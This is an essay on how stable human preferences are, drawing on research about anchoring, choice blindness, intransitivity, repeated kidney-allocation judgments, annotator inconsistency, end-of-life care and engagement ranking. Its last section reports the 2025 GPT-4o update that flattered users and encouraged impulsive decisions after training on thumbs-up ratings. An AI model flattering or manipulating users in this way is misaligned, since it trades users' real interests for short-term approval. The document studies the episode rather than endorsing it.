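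Later experiments have found smaller effects. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found that the starting figure had much less influence, so the $40 gap for the keyboard should not be taken as typical. Checking that a patient would accept more risk as the life offered gets longer tests whether the patient's trade-offs are orderly. Whatever the size of the effect, this check can't show whether the first figure came from the patient or from an example in the question.

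### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

Asking people for their reasons may not show whether a preference is real, because people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. Many explained the choice they hadn't made as fluently as their real choices, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

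This is called choice blindness. In a later study by the same group, people who chose between the faces again tended to pick the one they wrongly believed they had chosen before, so a false belief about a past choice can help create a preference.

Researchers have tried such switches with answers to moral questions as well as with faces. Strangers' faces matter little to most people, and a patient would surely be more likely to notice if someone swapped a refusal of ventilation for an acceptance. But older people often forget that their treatment wishes have changed, so a patient who agrees with an old form read aloud has not given strong evidence that the form was right. The same doubt applies to the phone calls in the 2013 trial, when the investigator read patients' choices back to them.

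### Cycles, or rankings that change

All these experiments concern how an answer depends on the question. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) went further and tested whether people's choices form cycles even when the question stays the same. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
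| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chance of winning each of five gambles, A to E, as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the larger prize in such pairs, taking A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The difference in chances between A and E was obvious, so he expected them to choose E, which was more likely to win. He screened 18 students, selected eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had them compare each pair 20 times over several weeks. Several showed the pattern he predicted.

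Nobody gave the same answer all 20 times to every pair, so Tversky needed a definition of transitivity that allows for wavering. Under his rule, someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should pick A over C at least half the time. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected his statistical test and found that only one of the eight students clearly broke this rule.

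Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) objected to the rule itself. A person can break it while having perfectly transitive preferences at every moment, as long as those preferences change. Imagine a patient with three moods, each of which occurs on a third of days:

- On some days she ranks home first, then a ward, then intensive care.
- On others she ranks a ward first, then intensive care, then home.
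- On the rest she ranks intensive care first, then home, then a ward.

She picks home over a ward, a ward over intensive care, and intensive care over home, each on two days in three. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her preferences are never circular at any one time.

Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore used a different test. It follows from the definition of transitivity that, for any mixture of transitive rankings,

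P(home over ward) + P(ward over intensive care) − P(home over intensive care) ≤ 1

The patient with three moods just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Someone who made each of the three circular choices 80% of the time would fail, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. With five options, choices that satisfy every inequality of this form can always be produced by a mixture of transitive rankings. Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that most were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment.

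Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because someone can pass without ever having a transitive ranking. If a person's preferences were circular in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest, they would pick each option in every pair half the time. That gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which passes easily. In a related criticism, Michael Birnbaum argued in 2011 that percentages discard information about which answers a person gave together, and that researchers should look at the whole pattern in each session. When he and his colleagues did this with gambles like Tversky's, they found few people who were truly intransitive.

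The experiments also forced people to pick one gamble, so they can't show whether someone had no ranking between two gambles. But they do suggest that cycles are rare, at least for small gambles. More often, a person's ranking is consistent on one day but has changed a week later. That is almost as much of a problem for someone acting on a stored answer, because a directive records the ranking a patient had on one day. The patient with three moods would have to be asked on many more days to reveal the mixture.

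### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott, whose experiment with Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later defended the idea that people have definite preferences. In his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), he proposed that people facing an unfamiliar choice respond impulsively and are easily influenced by how it is presented. With practice, real consequences and feedback, they find out what they want, and their choices become stable. On this view, the experiments mostly show how inexperienced people choose. Slovic and others who think people construct their preferences reply that there may be no existing preference to discover, and that practice can simply teach someone a habit.

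Experience reduces some anomalies. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that preference reversals largely disappeared after experimenters used people's inconsistent answers to win real money from them a few times. James Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals also declined when people repeatedly bid for the gambles in an auction and saw the results. In 2003 List offered people at a sports-card show the chance to swap a souvenir they had just received for another of similar value. Since he had assigned the souvenirs at random, about half should have swapped. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with 45% of professional dealers. Dealers may have been less attached to their possessions from the start, but List also found that visitors who traded more often were more willing to swap.

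Settled answers still don't prove that people discovered a preference. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) ran repeated auctions and found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. The prizes and chances were known from the start, so if people were only learning what a gamble was worth to them, other people's bids should not have affected their own. Starmer and other colleagues later found that market experience could remove the usual preference reversal and produce the opposite one. So feedback matters as well as practice, and some kinds of feedback shape preferences instead of revealing them.

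Halpern and colleagues point out that people rarely make choices about the end of life and have few chances to learn whether they chose well. Answering a researcher's question every four months is not practice in Plott's sense, because the answer has no consequences. Most people fill in a directive once or twice, and by the time it takes effect they can no longer revise it.

Some patients get closer to the conditions Plott had in mind. People on dialysis have treatment several times a week and can stop. In the deliberation trial, 59% of the patients had been in intensive care before, so ventilators and feeding tubes may have been less abstract to them than to healthy people. A doctor can also offer ventilation for a few days and then ask a patient who has recovered enough to speak whether to continue or to use it again. But patients can find out whether a ventilator was worth it only if they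 accept one and survive, as Sheila did, so we never learn whether those who refused one and died would have changed their minds.

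## Repeated moral judgments and the models trained on them

If a person's ranking changes with her mood, researchers need her answers from many days to see a pattern, and they can't ask that of a seriously ill patient. Healthy volunteers, however, can answer the same question ten or twenty times in two weeks. Researchers, mostly at Duke University, have collected such repeated answers to the moral question of which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

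In one pair, both patients have waited five years and would gain ten years of life. Patient A is obese and has no dependent children, but didn't drink and has no convictions for violent crime. Patient B has a normal weight and three dependent children, but had one drink a day before diagnosis and has two such convictions. Participants see this pair several times among dozens of others. The patients swap sides at random and their features appear in a different order each time, so participants are less likely to recognise the pair and answer from memory.

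Participants' health and circumstances rarely change much in two weeks, and the patients' details don't change, so this design avoids some of the problems with hospital interviews. But the participants are laypeople choosing between imaginary patients. Doctors or people waiting for a kidney might be more or less consistent.

### The first test

Boerstler and colleagues held ten sessions over two weeks and analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. They designed some of the repeated pairs to be easy and others to be controversial. In the second study, participants gave their usual answer to the easy pairs about 99% of the time, and to the controversial ones 86% to 88% of the time. Across both studies, the researchers estimated that answers to controversial pairs changed around 10% to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated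 pair.

Most of the changes in people's answers seem to come from close calls. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and therefore how far apart the two patients were by that person's own standards. On the controversial pairs, people answered more consistently when the gap was wider, with a rank correlation of 0.54. People also took longer when they went against their usual answer. For one pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. Careless clicking would more likely produce fast answers than slow ones.

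### Four hundred people, up to five sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which asked people to complete five sessions of 60 pairs each, with six pairs appearing twice in every session. OpenAI and Duke University helped fund this study and the earlier one. One author, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, discloses that he owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors and sits on an AI advisory panel for another firm, Grow Therapy.

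Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, fewer than a third of those who started. If these people were more conscientious than the rest, the study understates how much people waver. It also covers a short period, since those who finished took an average of 201 hours, or just over eight days.

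On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one feature favoured one patient and the remaining seven favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split, as in the example above. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often.

These rates come from response stability, which is how often people give their usual answer. A score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score well above 50%. Someone who completed three sessions saw each repeated pair six times. If they had tossed a coin each time, their more frequent answer would have made up 66% of the total on average, or 62% with ten tosses.

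### Does the person's rule change?

A person can change an answer without changing how they weigh the patients' features, as when they hesitate over a close call. To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random pairs, and calculated what they call model stability:

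model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Identical predictions score 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

Some disagreement would appear even if the person never changed, because 60 choices are too few to pin down the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by inventing participants who always followed the same fixed rule. These are the results from their second study, before any correction for chance:

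| Models compared | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two sessions of an invented participant with a fixed rule | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 80% |
| Two different people, using all their sessions | 73% |

If real people's rules are about as easy to fit as the invented one, a little over half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would have arisen without any change of mind. People seem to agree with their own earlier selves only slightly more than with strangers, but that comparison is uneven because the models of different people used several times as much data and so contained less random error.

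Keswani and colleagues also tested for drift, which most of the hospital studies did not, by checking whether sessions further apart disagreed more. The rank correlation between elapsed time and model stability was −0.12, which is statistically significant but means that time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings. Over a few days, then, people's judgments mostly fluctuated. A slow drift over months or years would be very hard to detect in a study this short.

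The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

| Group | People | Pattern across sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steadier answers, steadier model | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steadier answers, less steady model | 49 | Did the same, but began with a more complex rule |
| Less steady answers, steadier model | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
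| Less steady answers, less steady model | 153 | Used the most features and often changed their weights |

The group sizes don't measure how common instability is, because a median split puts about half the people in each group however stable they are. The grouping may also be flawed, because the researchers scored each person by adding up model stability between consecutive sessions. Unless they corrected for missing sessions, someone who stopped after three would score lower than an equally stable person who finished all five.

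Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. On average, it made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for the least stable group than for the most stable. The grouping guarantees part of this result, because erratic answers are hard to predict and also make a person's session models disagree, which puts that person in the least stable group.

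A language model fine-tuned on half of everyone's choices made more errors than the individual models in all four groups. Pooling data from many people therefore didn't make up for individual inconsistency, at least for predicting what one person would say. For three of the four sessions used for training, the individual models for the least stable group also got worse as the number of choices between the training and test data increased.

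### How well anyone could predict an inconsistent person

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a pair 87% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Their answers from two single sessions will match if both are the usual answer (probability 0.87² = 0.757) or both are the unusual one (0.13² = 0.017). The answers will therefore differ about 23% of the time (1 − 0.757 − 0.017 = 0.226). A group that averages 87% would show less disagreement if some members always gave the same answer and others answered almost at random. With the spread that Boerstler's team found, the figure would be about 19%.

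The best way to predict this person's answers is to guess their usual answer to each question, which is right 87% of the time. No model given only the details of the two patients can do better, because the person sometimes answers differently when the details are identical. More training data can improve the model's predictions of the usual answers but not of the exceptions. A model could beat 87% only if it were also given something that affects the person's answer on the day, such as how tired they are.

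The limit differs from pair to pair. It is about 99% for the easy kidney pairs, so a model's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many close calls are in the test.

A model can also predict a person better than the person's own earlier answer does. In this example, the earlier answer matches the later one only 77% of the time, because both may be exceptions to the rule, while a model that has learned the usual answer scores 87%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the rate at which people agree with themselves as the highest accuracy a model can reach. When there are only two options and people are equally steady, the limit is

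highest accuracy = (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) / 2

Inconsistent answers can also damage a reward model, the model that scores an AI system's outputs during training, without lowering its accuracy much. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) trained reward models on a public set of human choices between AI answers after reversing some of the choices. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers narrowed steadily as more choices were reversed. It halved at 16% for a small model and at 33% for a larger one.

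Reversing the closest 30% of choices did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. People waver most on close calls, so random errors may not show the effect of real inconsistency well. Real wavering should still do less damage than this test did, because Wu reversed every choice in the targeted group, while a wavering rater reverses only some.

### Raters who judge the same AI answers twice

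Developers could measure this wavering by giving raters the same comparison twice, but few researchers do. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Researchers usually report agreement between different raters instead.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten people returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall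 rate could plausibly be between 57% and 78%, and the uncertainty is greater still because only ten people made them.

The 68% counts how often people's answers matched on two occasions, so it is not directly comparable with the 86% to 88% for controversial kidney pairs, which counts how often people gave their usual answer. By the formula above, matching 68% of the time corresponds to giving the usual answer about 80% of the time. The conversion is rough, since some people are steadier than others and participants could call the second comparison a tie. It suggests that choices between chatbot answers were somewhat less steady than choices between patients, but by less than the raw figures imply.

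The researchers then trained a reward model on the clear preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. People repeated their clear preferences only 74% of the time, but that rate of self-agreement would still allow an accuracy of up to about 85%. The shortfall isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because the model was tested on people whose choices were not in the training data, and they may have wanted different things from the people it was trained on.

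Figures for agreement between raters are easier to find but depend on how researchers count. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels for each pair of AI answers. All three agreed on 39% of pairs and only two agreed on 53%, so two raters agreed about 57% of the time on average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites 81% for MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and 66% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead cites 63% for MT-Bench. The original MT-Bench study reports both figures, 63% with ties counted and 81% with ties left out.

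To find out how much of the disagreement between raters reflects different views, researchers need to measure how often the same people, labelling the same items, agree with each other and with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues measured both by having sixteen people label short texts twice, two weeks apart. The raters judged, for example, whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. They were not choosing between AI answers, and the researchers picked the texts because they had divided earlier raters.

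| | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Same person, two weeks later | 74% |
| Two different people | 67% |

Two people with the same leanings on every text would agree with each other as often as each agrees with themselves, which is 74% of the time. So even if everyone held the same views, about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between people would remain, and individual inconsistency could account for roughly three quarters of the disagreement on these texts. The share would be higher if some people remembered their first answers, because memory makes people look more consistent than they are.

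The order in which answers are shown can also make judgments inconsistent. When Feng and colleagues tested human judges on pairs of similar answers, up to a third of their judgments changed when the two answers swapped places. AI judges can be more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that they agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. But a judge that always favoured the first answer would also give the same judgment whenever it saw the same pair in the same order, so consistency alone is no reason to replace human raters.

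### Reflection, simplification or fatigue

In the kidney study, the two groups with steadier answers came to rely more on a single feature. A participant might weigh all eight features in the first session and by the fifth look mostly at how many years of life each patient would gain. She could make the same choices because she had concluded, after 240 cases, that years of life are what matter, because she had found a shortcut that usually gives the answer she would have reached anyway, or because she was tired of the task.

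A model of her values should follow her later answers if she has thought it through, and her earlier ones if she is tired. If she has found a good shortcut, either set will do for ordinary cases, but her later answers could be misleading in an unusual case where a feature the shortcut ignores should be decisive.

The timing of the change would give a clue to its cause. Tiredness within a session should build up over its 60 pairs and mostly disappear by the next session, while a considered change should carry over. But boredom with the whole study would also carry over, so researchers would need to vary the possible causes too, for instance by giving some participants shorter sessions or time to reflect.

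Simulations avoid the problem because the researchers decide what changes. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated participants who simplified their rule, made it more complex or replaced it. They also distinguished noise in the answers, which is greatest when two options are close, from noise in the weights given to each factor. In real data, a person whose weights vary from day to day can look much like one whose weights are fixed but whose answers vary when the options are close.

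Response times don't settle the matter either. The least stable group in the kidney study answered faster than the group whose answers varied but whose models stayed stable, which could mean that the least stable group rushed. Across the repeated pairs, though, longer response times went with less stable answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to see what they read before choosing between two AI answers. Raters agreed with each other more when they had reread an answer but less when they had taken a long time overall. A slow answer can evidently reflect either careful checking or a hard choice, and only a record of what the person read helps to distinguish the two.

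Asking people why they changed their minds may not help, because people who rate AI answers often don't notice when their choice has been switched. Psychologists found the same effect, called choice blindness, with photographs of faces. In 200 trials with 50 people, Wu presented the answer each person had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed the switch 91% of the time, and some defended the answer they had rejected. If people can miss a switch made moments after they chose, they may also be unable to say why today's answer differs from last week's.

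## The gap between what people say and what they do

If people can't always explain or even recognise their answers, an obvious alternative is to watch what they do. In medicine, that means comparing the treatment people said they wanted with the treatment they later had.

### Recorded wishes and the care that followed

For *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes* (2021), Glass, Wang and colleagues surveyed the next of kin of 715 people who had died aged 65 or over. Depending on the question, 85% to 95% of those who answered said the person had received the care they wanted. These figures rely on relatives' memories, and a relative who agreed to a treatment may prefer to think that the patient wanted it.

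Comparing written wishes with treatment records avoids that problem but creates another. *A randomised controlled trial of an advance care planning intervention* reports how often the care of patients with incurable cancer matched a wish on file:

| Decision | Planning group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resuscitation | 75% | 23% |
| Ventilation | 49% | 12% |
| Intensive care | 28% | 11% |
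| Place of death | 49% | 26% |

Yet the two groups received much the same care. Nobody in either group had resuscitation or ventilation, and similar shares of each group died at home, in hospital and in hospices. The rates differ because the researchers counted a match only if the patient's wish was on file. A patient who didn't want resuscitation, never said so and never received it counted as a mismatch. The 52-point gap for resuscitation therefore shows that planning put more wishes on file, but not that it changed anyone's treatment.

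*Communication Tools for End-of-Life Decision-Making in Ambulatory Care Settings* combines two studies in which such tools led to a 17% increase in how often care matched patients' wishes. That estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how each study counted patients with no wish on file.

There is better evidence that orders on file are associated with different care. *Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents* is about a US form on which a doctor records a patient's wishes as medical orders. Californian nursing home residents whose forms ruled out resuscitation and ordered comfort care had 4.6 fewer hospital admissions per 100 resident-years than those whose forms ordered resuscitation and full treatment. The analysis adjusts for how ill the residents were and which home they lived in. But the form may not be the cause, because residents who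 choose comfort care on it may also refuse to go to hospital when asked at the time.

Residents whose forms specified full treatment used hospitals as much as residents with no form. We would expect this if doctors give full treatment unless told not to. A resident who wanted only comfort care but had no form would probably have received full treatment too, and an observer would wrongly infer that they wanted it.

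A document can also fail because nobody reads it. *Advance Care Planning* notes that some people keep their living will in a safe deposit box or glovebox and never show it to a doctor. In other cases the family decides, and families often want something different from what the patient wants. In *Elements of End-of-Life Discussions Associated With Patients’ Reported Outcomes*, lung cancer patients and their caregivers agreed on the best place for end-of-life care in 56% of cases, compared with about 32% expected by chance. *The congruence between the preferred and actual places of death* reports that Chinese cancer patients were more likely to die where they wanted if their family knew their preference.

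Finally, the patient may have changed their mind. Sheila was put on a ventilator against her directive and was glad of it, but a study of this kind would count her care as a failure. *Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care* partly addresses this by dividing a patient's records into the periods between conversations about goals and judging the care in each period separately. If a period has no such conversation, the researchers call the match between care and goals uncertain.

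A mismatch between wishes and care can be hard to explain even when the wishes are up to date. *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care* used a week or more in a hospice as the sign of comfort-focused care. Among patients who prioritized longer life, 61% of those who had done no planning received care that matched this priority, compared with 37% of those who had done some. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, planning may have led these patients to receive comfort-focused care against their wishes, or it may have changed their wishes.

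The care a patient receives is a poor measure of revealed preference because it depends on the family, the doctor and how records are kept, as well as on the patient's choice.

### When money is at stake

Economists can make a cleaner comparison, because they can ask people what they would pay for something and then offer to sell it. People usually say they would pay more than they do, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias. Estimates vary widely. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* puts the average at 21%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, finds that people overstate by a factor of about two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports an average ratio of 3.2 across 159 comparisons.

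Part of the spread probably comes from differences in what people were valuing. Shoppers know roughly what a kettle is worth to them, but few people have had to put a price on a cleaner river. Averages can also mislead, because a few studies report very large ratios. If five studies found ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 9, the average would be 2.8, even though four of the five found an overstatement of 50% or less.

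Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate what they will pay by more when the product is more valuable. Their answers therefore may not rank goods correctly, as they would if everyone exaggerated everything by the same factor. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that indirect methods, which infer a price from other answers, overstate what people will pay by more than asking them directly does.

The gap between what people say and what they do is the best argument for revealed preference. A choice has consequences for the person who makes it, while an answer usually commits the speaker to nothing and can make them look good. A mother who tells her daughter that she wouldn't want to be a burden may be saying what she thinks a considerate parent ought to say.

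Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, accept that self-reports shouldn't be taken at face value but argue against ignoring them. People may buy things to impress others, just as they may give answers to impress others, and self-reports can help to predict what people will do. Interviewers can also ask about a choice before anyone has to make it, which advance directives depend on. For example, a diner can say at four o'clock how many courses she plans to eat at eight.

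### When choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's real interests. They identify five conditions under which the two are likely to differ, mostly with evidence about savings:

- People choose passively. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, but 86% to 96% had joined if the company enrolled them automatically.
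- The choice is complex. For every ten extra funds on a plan's menu, the share of employees who join is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.
- People have little experience of the choice. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, probably because they haven't yet learned to avoid them.
- Somebody is selling something. Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ roughly tenfold, partly because of marketing.
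- The costs and benefits come at different times.

The last condition can make one person's choices contradict each other. Suppose a person gives anything in the future half the weight of anything today, and an investment would lower her well-being by 4 units on the day she makes it and raise it by 6 a month later. Well in advance, she values the investment at −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, so she plans to make it. When the day comes, she values it at −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she doesn't. If she had been offered a binding contract beforehand, she would have signed it and revealed the opposite preference.

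Passive choice can make behaviour consistent even when it doesn't reflect what a person wants. An employee who stays out of a retirement plan for years, for example, may only be putting off the paperwork. Decisions near the end of life meet at least three of the five conditions, because they are complex, most people have never made one, and treatment often starts unless somebody objects.

At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Either they wanted to save more and procrastinated, or they never wanted to and gave the respectable answer.

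Other behaviour can help decide such cases. Beshears and colleagues cite American figures in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to. Giving up cigarettes for a day is unpleasant, so the wish to quit is hard to dismiss as insincere.

### One call at poker, two opposite explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine a person's preferences in every case without further assumptions.

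Their example is a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has three kings and two tens, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat her: the other two tens. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. Here are two explanations:

| | What she wants | How she judges Bob's hand | What she expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
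| Money | To win | By the cards | To win |
| Love | To flatter Bob by letting him win | By his confidence | To lose |

Calling makes sense in both cases, given what she believes. Her preferences and beliefs in one case are the exact opposite of those in the other. One of the beliefs must be mistaken, but we can't tell which from the call.

In general, Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two things nobody can observe:

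behaviour = planner(preferences)

The planner is whatever turns a person's preferences into actions, including all their errors and biases. Any set of preferences will fit the person's behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores those preferences and just produces that behaviour. So even someone who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any set of preferences.

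Scientists often favour the simplest explanation that fits when they face this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that Alice wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and always succeeds. A third is that she wants the opposite and always fails. A believable account of a person is longer than any of these, because it has to specify each of their biases, such as how far an arbitrary number sways what they would pay for wine. Any believable account can also be reversed, by giving the person opposite preferences and a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given, and the reversed account takes hardly any longer to write down.

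An AI system that acted on the wrong account could do great harm, even if that account fit the evidence perfectly. But the theorem is less bleak than it sounds, because it allows for planners that nobody would take seriously. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes, so they must share assumptions about which mistakes are likely. If we assume that Alice can recognise a losing hand, we could show her Bob's cards and infer what she wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that they cannot come from observation alone.

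Speaking is also behaviour, so if we ask Alice what she wants, we still have to assume that she knows the answer and usually tells the truth. That seems safer than assuming she never makes mistakes at cards, which is a reason to use her words and choices together.

### Posts that hold attention and posts that people want

Social media companies have relied heavily on behaviour. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting how each user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users wanted the posts this method chose. For each of 806 American users, they collected the top ten posts from the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these posts in random order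 and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| | All posts | Political posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour favoured it. When asked, they favoured it only slightly overall and rated it worse for politics. The political gap is modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked political post would get a better rating than a recent one about 45% of the time.

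Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten posts each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less political hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A defender of revealed preference could argue that people enjoy angry posts and won't admit it, but this result makes that less likely, because people who only wanted to look respectable would surely have rejected attacks on the other side too.

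The same result is a drawback of ranking by stated preference, because people could see fewer opposing views. However, the researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and half of those posts came from the engagement ranking. They also measured both feeds at a single point in time, so they can't say whether people's answers or their engagement would be more stable over time.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to explain how a company that wants its users to be happy can still misjudge what they want. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl because guests emptied it, which is fine if the bowl held salad but not if it held crisps that the guests were hoping would go away.

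In the model, each post is worth v to a user who is still interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each post, there is a probability q that the user is still interested. There is also a probability p that the user carries on impulsively, interested or not. On average,

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the user is interested and the second covers the time after that. With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 (figures chosen for this example), making posts more compulsive has these effects:

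| Chance of carrying on impulsively (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 0.5, so a user who foresees this stops visiting. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. It could not tell from the length of visits that anything was wrong, because better content could also raise the number of posts viewed from five to six. If better content did this by raising q to 5/6, with no impulsive viewing, the net benefit would be 3 instead of 1.5.

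Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid normative assumptions of this kind, but this one is open to dispute. For example, someone who enjoys an idle hour online and feels guilty afterwards may be wrong to feel guilty.

### Approval now and judgment later

Ratings can go wrong in a similar way if people give them too soon. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off,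 but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so OpenAI had asked users what they preferred, though only about the answer on the screen. The problem was therefore not simply that it relied on behaviour instead of asking. The episode is not a clean experiment, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also did not report whether the users who liked the new version in the trial later thought worse of it.

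In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate chatbot conversations immediately, and again when they opened a related email. The participants rated 71 conversations both times, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Ratings of relevance and accuracy also fell more often than they rose.

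The evidence is weak. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and barely so. With five measures, there is a fair chance that one would reach that level by luck. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the difference was not significant, which would make sense if the changes came from only a few people.

The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe that turned out to be confusing and made too little food. Both learned something about the answer, but what they wanted from a chatbot may not have changed. If so, later ratings are better because they draw on more facts, as in Jeffrey's model.

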